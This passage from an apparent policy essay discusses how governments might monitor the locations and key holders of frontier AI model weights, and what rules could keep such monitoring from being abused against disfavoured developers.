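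Each developer could keep the detailed register and send the government only a daily fingerprint of it, as with the access logs described earlier. But officials could not then routinely compare the register with outside logs, so they would lose many of the alarms. As a compromise, developers could give officials the country, operator and key holder for each copy but keep the addresses and security details themselves. If several authorities needed the information, they could share it through a protected channel. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential AI safety reports.

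A central list seems justified only if it makes the weights safer overall. Several governments and companies may already know where the main data centres are, so a spy would learn little from country-level entries. A list of key holders would be much more useful to someone planning to bribe them, so the monitoring body should keep those names on a separate, isolated system.

The most serious objection is that a government could use monitoring against companies it dislikes. This is a practical concern in the United States, where a judge found that one version of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. An administration in a similar dispute could send inspectors every week, leak a false alarm before a share sale or delay approval of a new site. With 100 false alarms a year, it would usually have an excuse. Monitoring could give developers another reason to want to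 escape government control.

Rules can reduce this danger. The monitoring body could choose inspection sites by public lottery, make the same number of visits per site for every developer, and seek a judge's approval for any extra visits. Congress could forbid the use of monitoring data in contract disputes and require the body to report every inspection to members of both parties. Developers would also need to be able to deploy after giving advance notice without waiting for approval, so that an official could not block a deployment by failing to respond.

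These protections work only if the body is somewhat independent of the White House. If a president can dismiss its leaders at will, they may find it hard to refuse an improper request. State authorities could provide additional oversight, but Davis Polk notes that in a December 2025 executive order, the administration threatened to sue states whose AI laws it considers too onerous. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

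An administration might also ignore an alarm about a developer whose leaders support it, or approve a transfer to a friendly government without telling Congress. An inspection lottery would not solve this problem, because officials could still ignore what they found. Reporting each confirmed discrepancy to a court or a congressional committee as well would make it harder for one office to suppress it.
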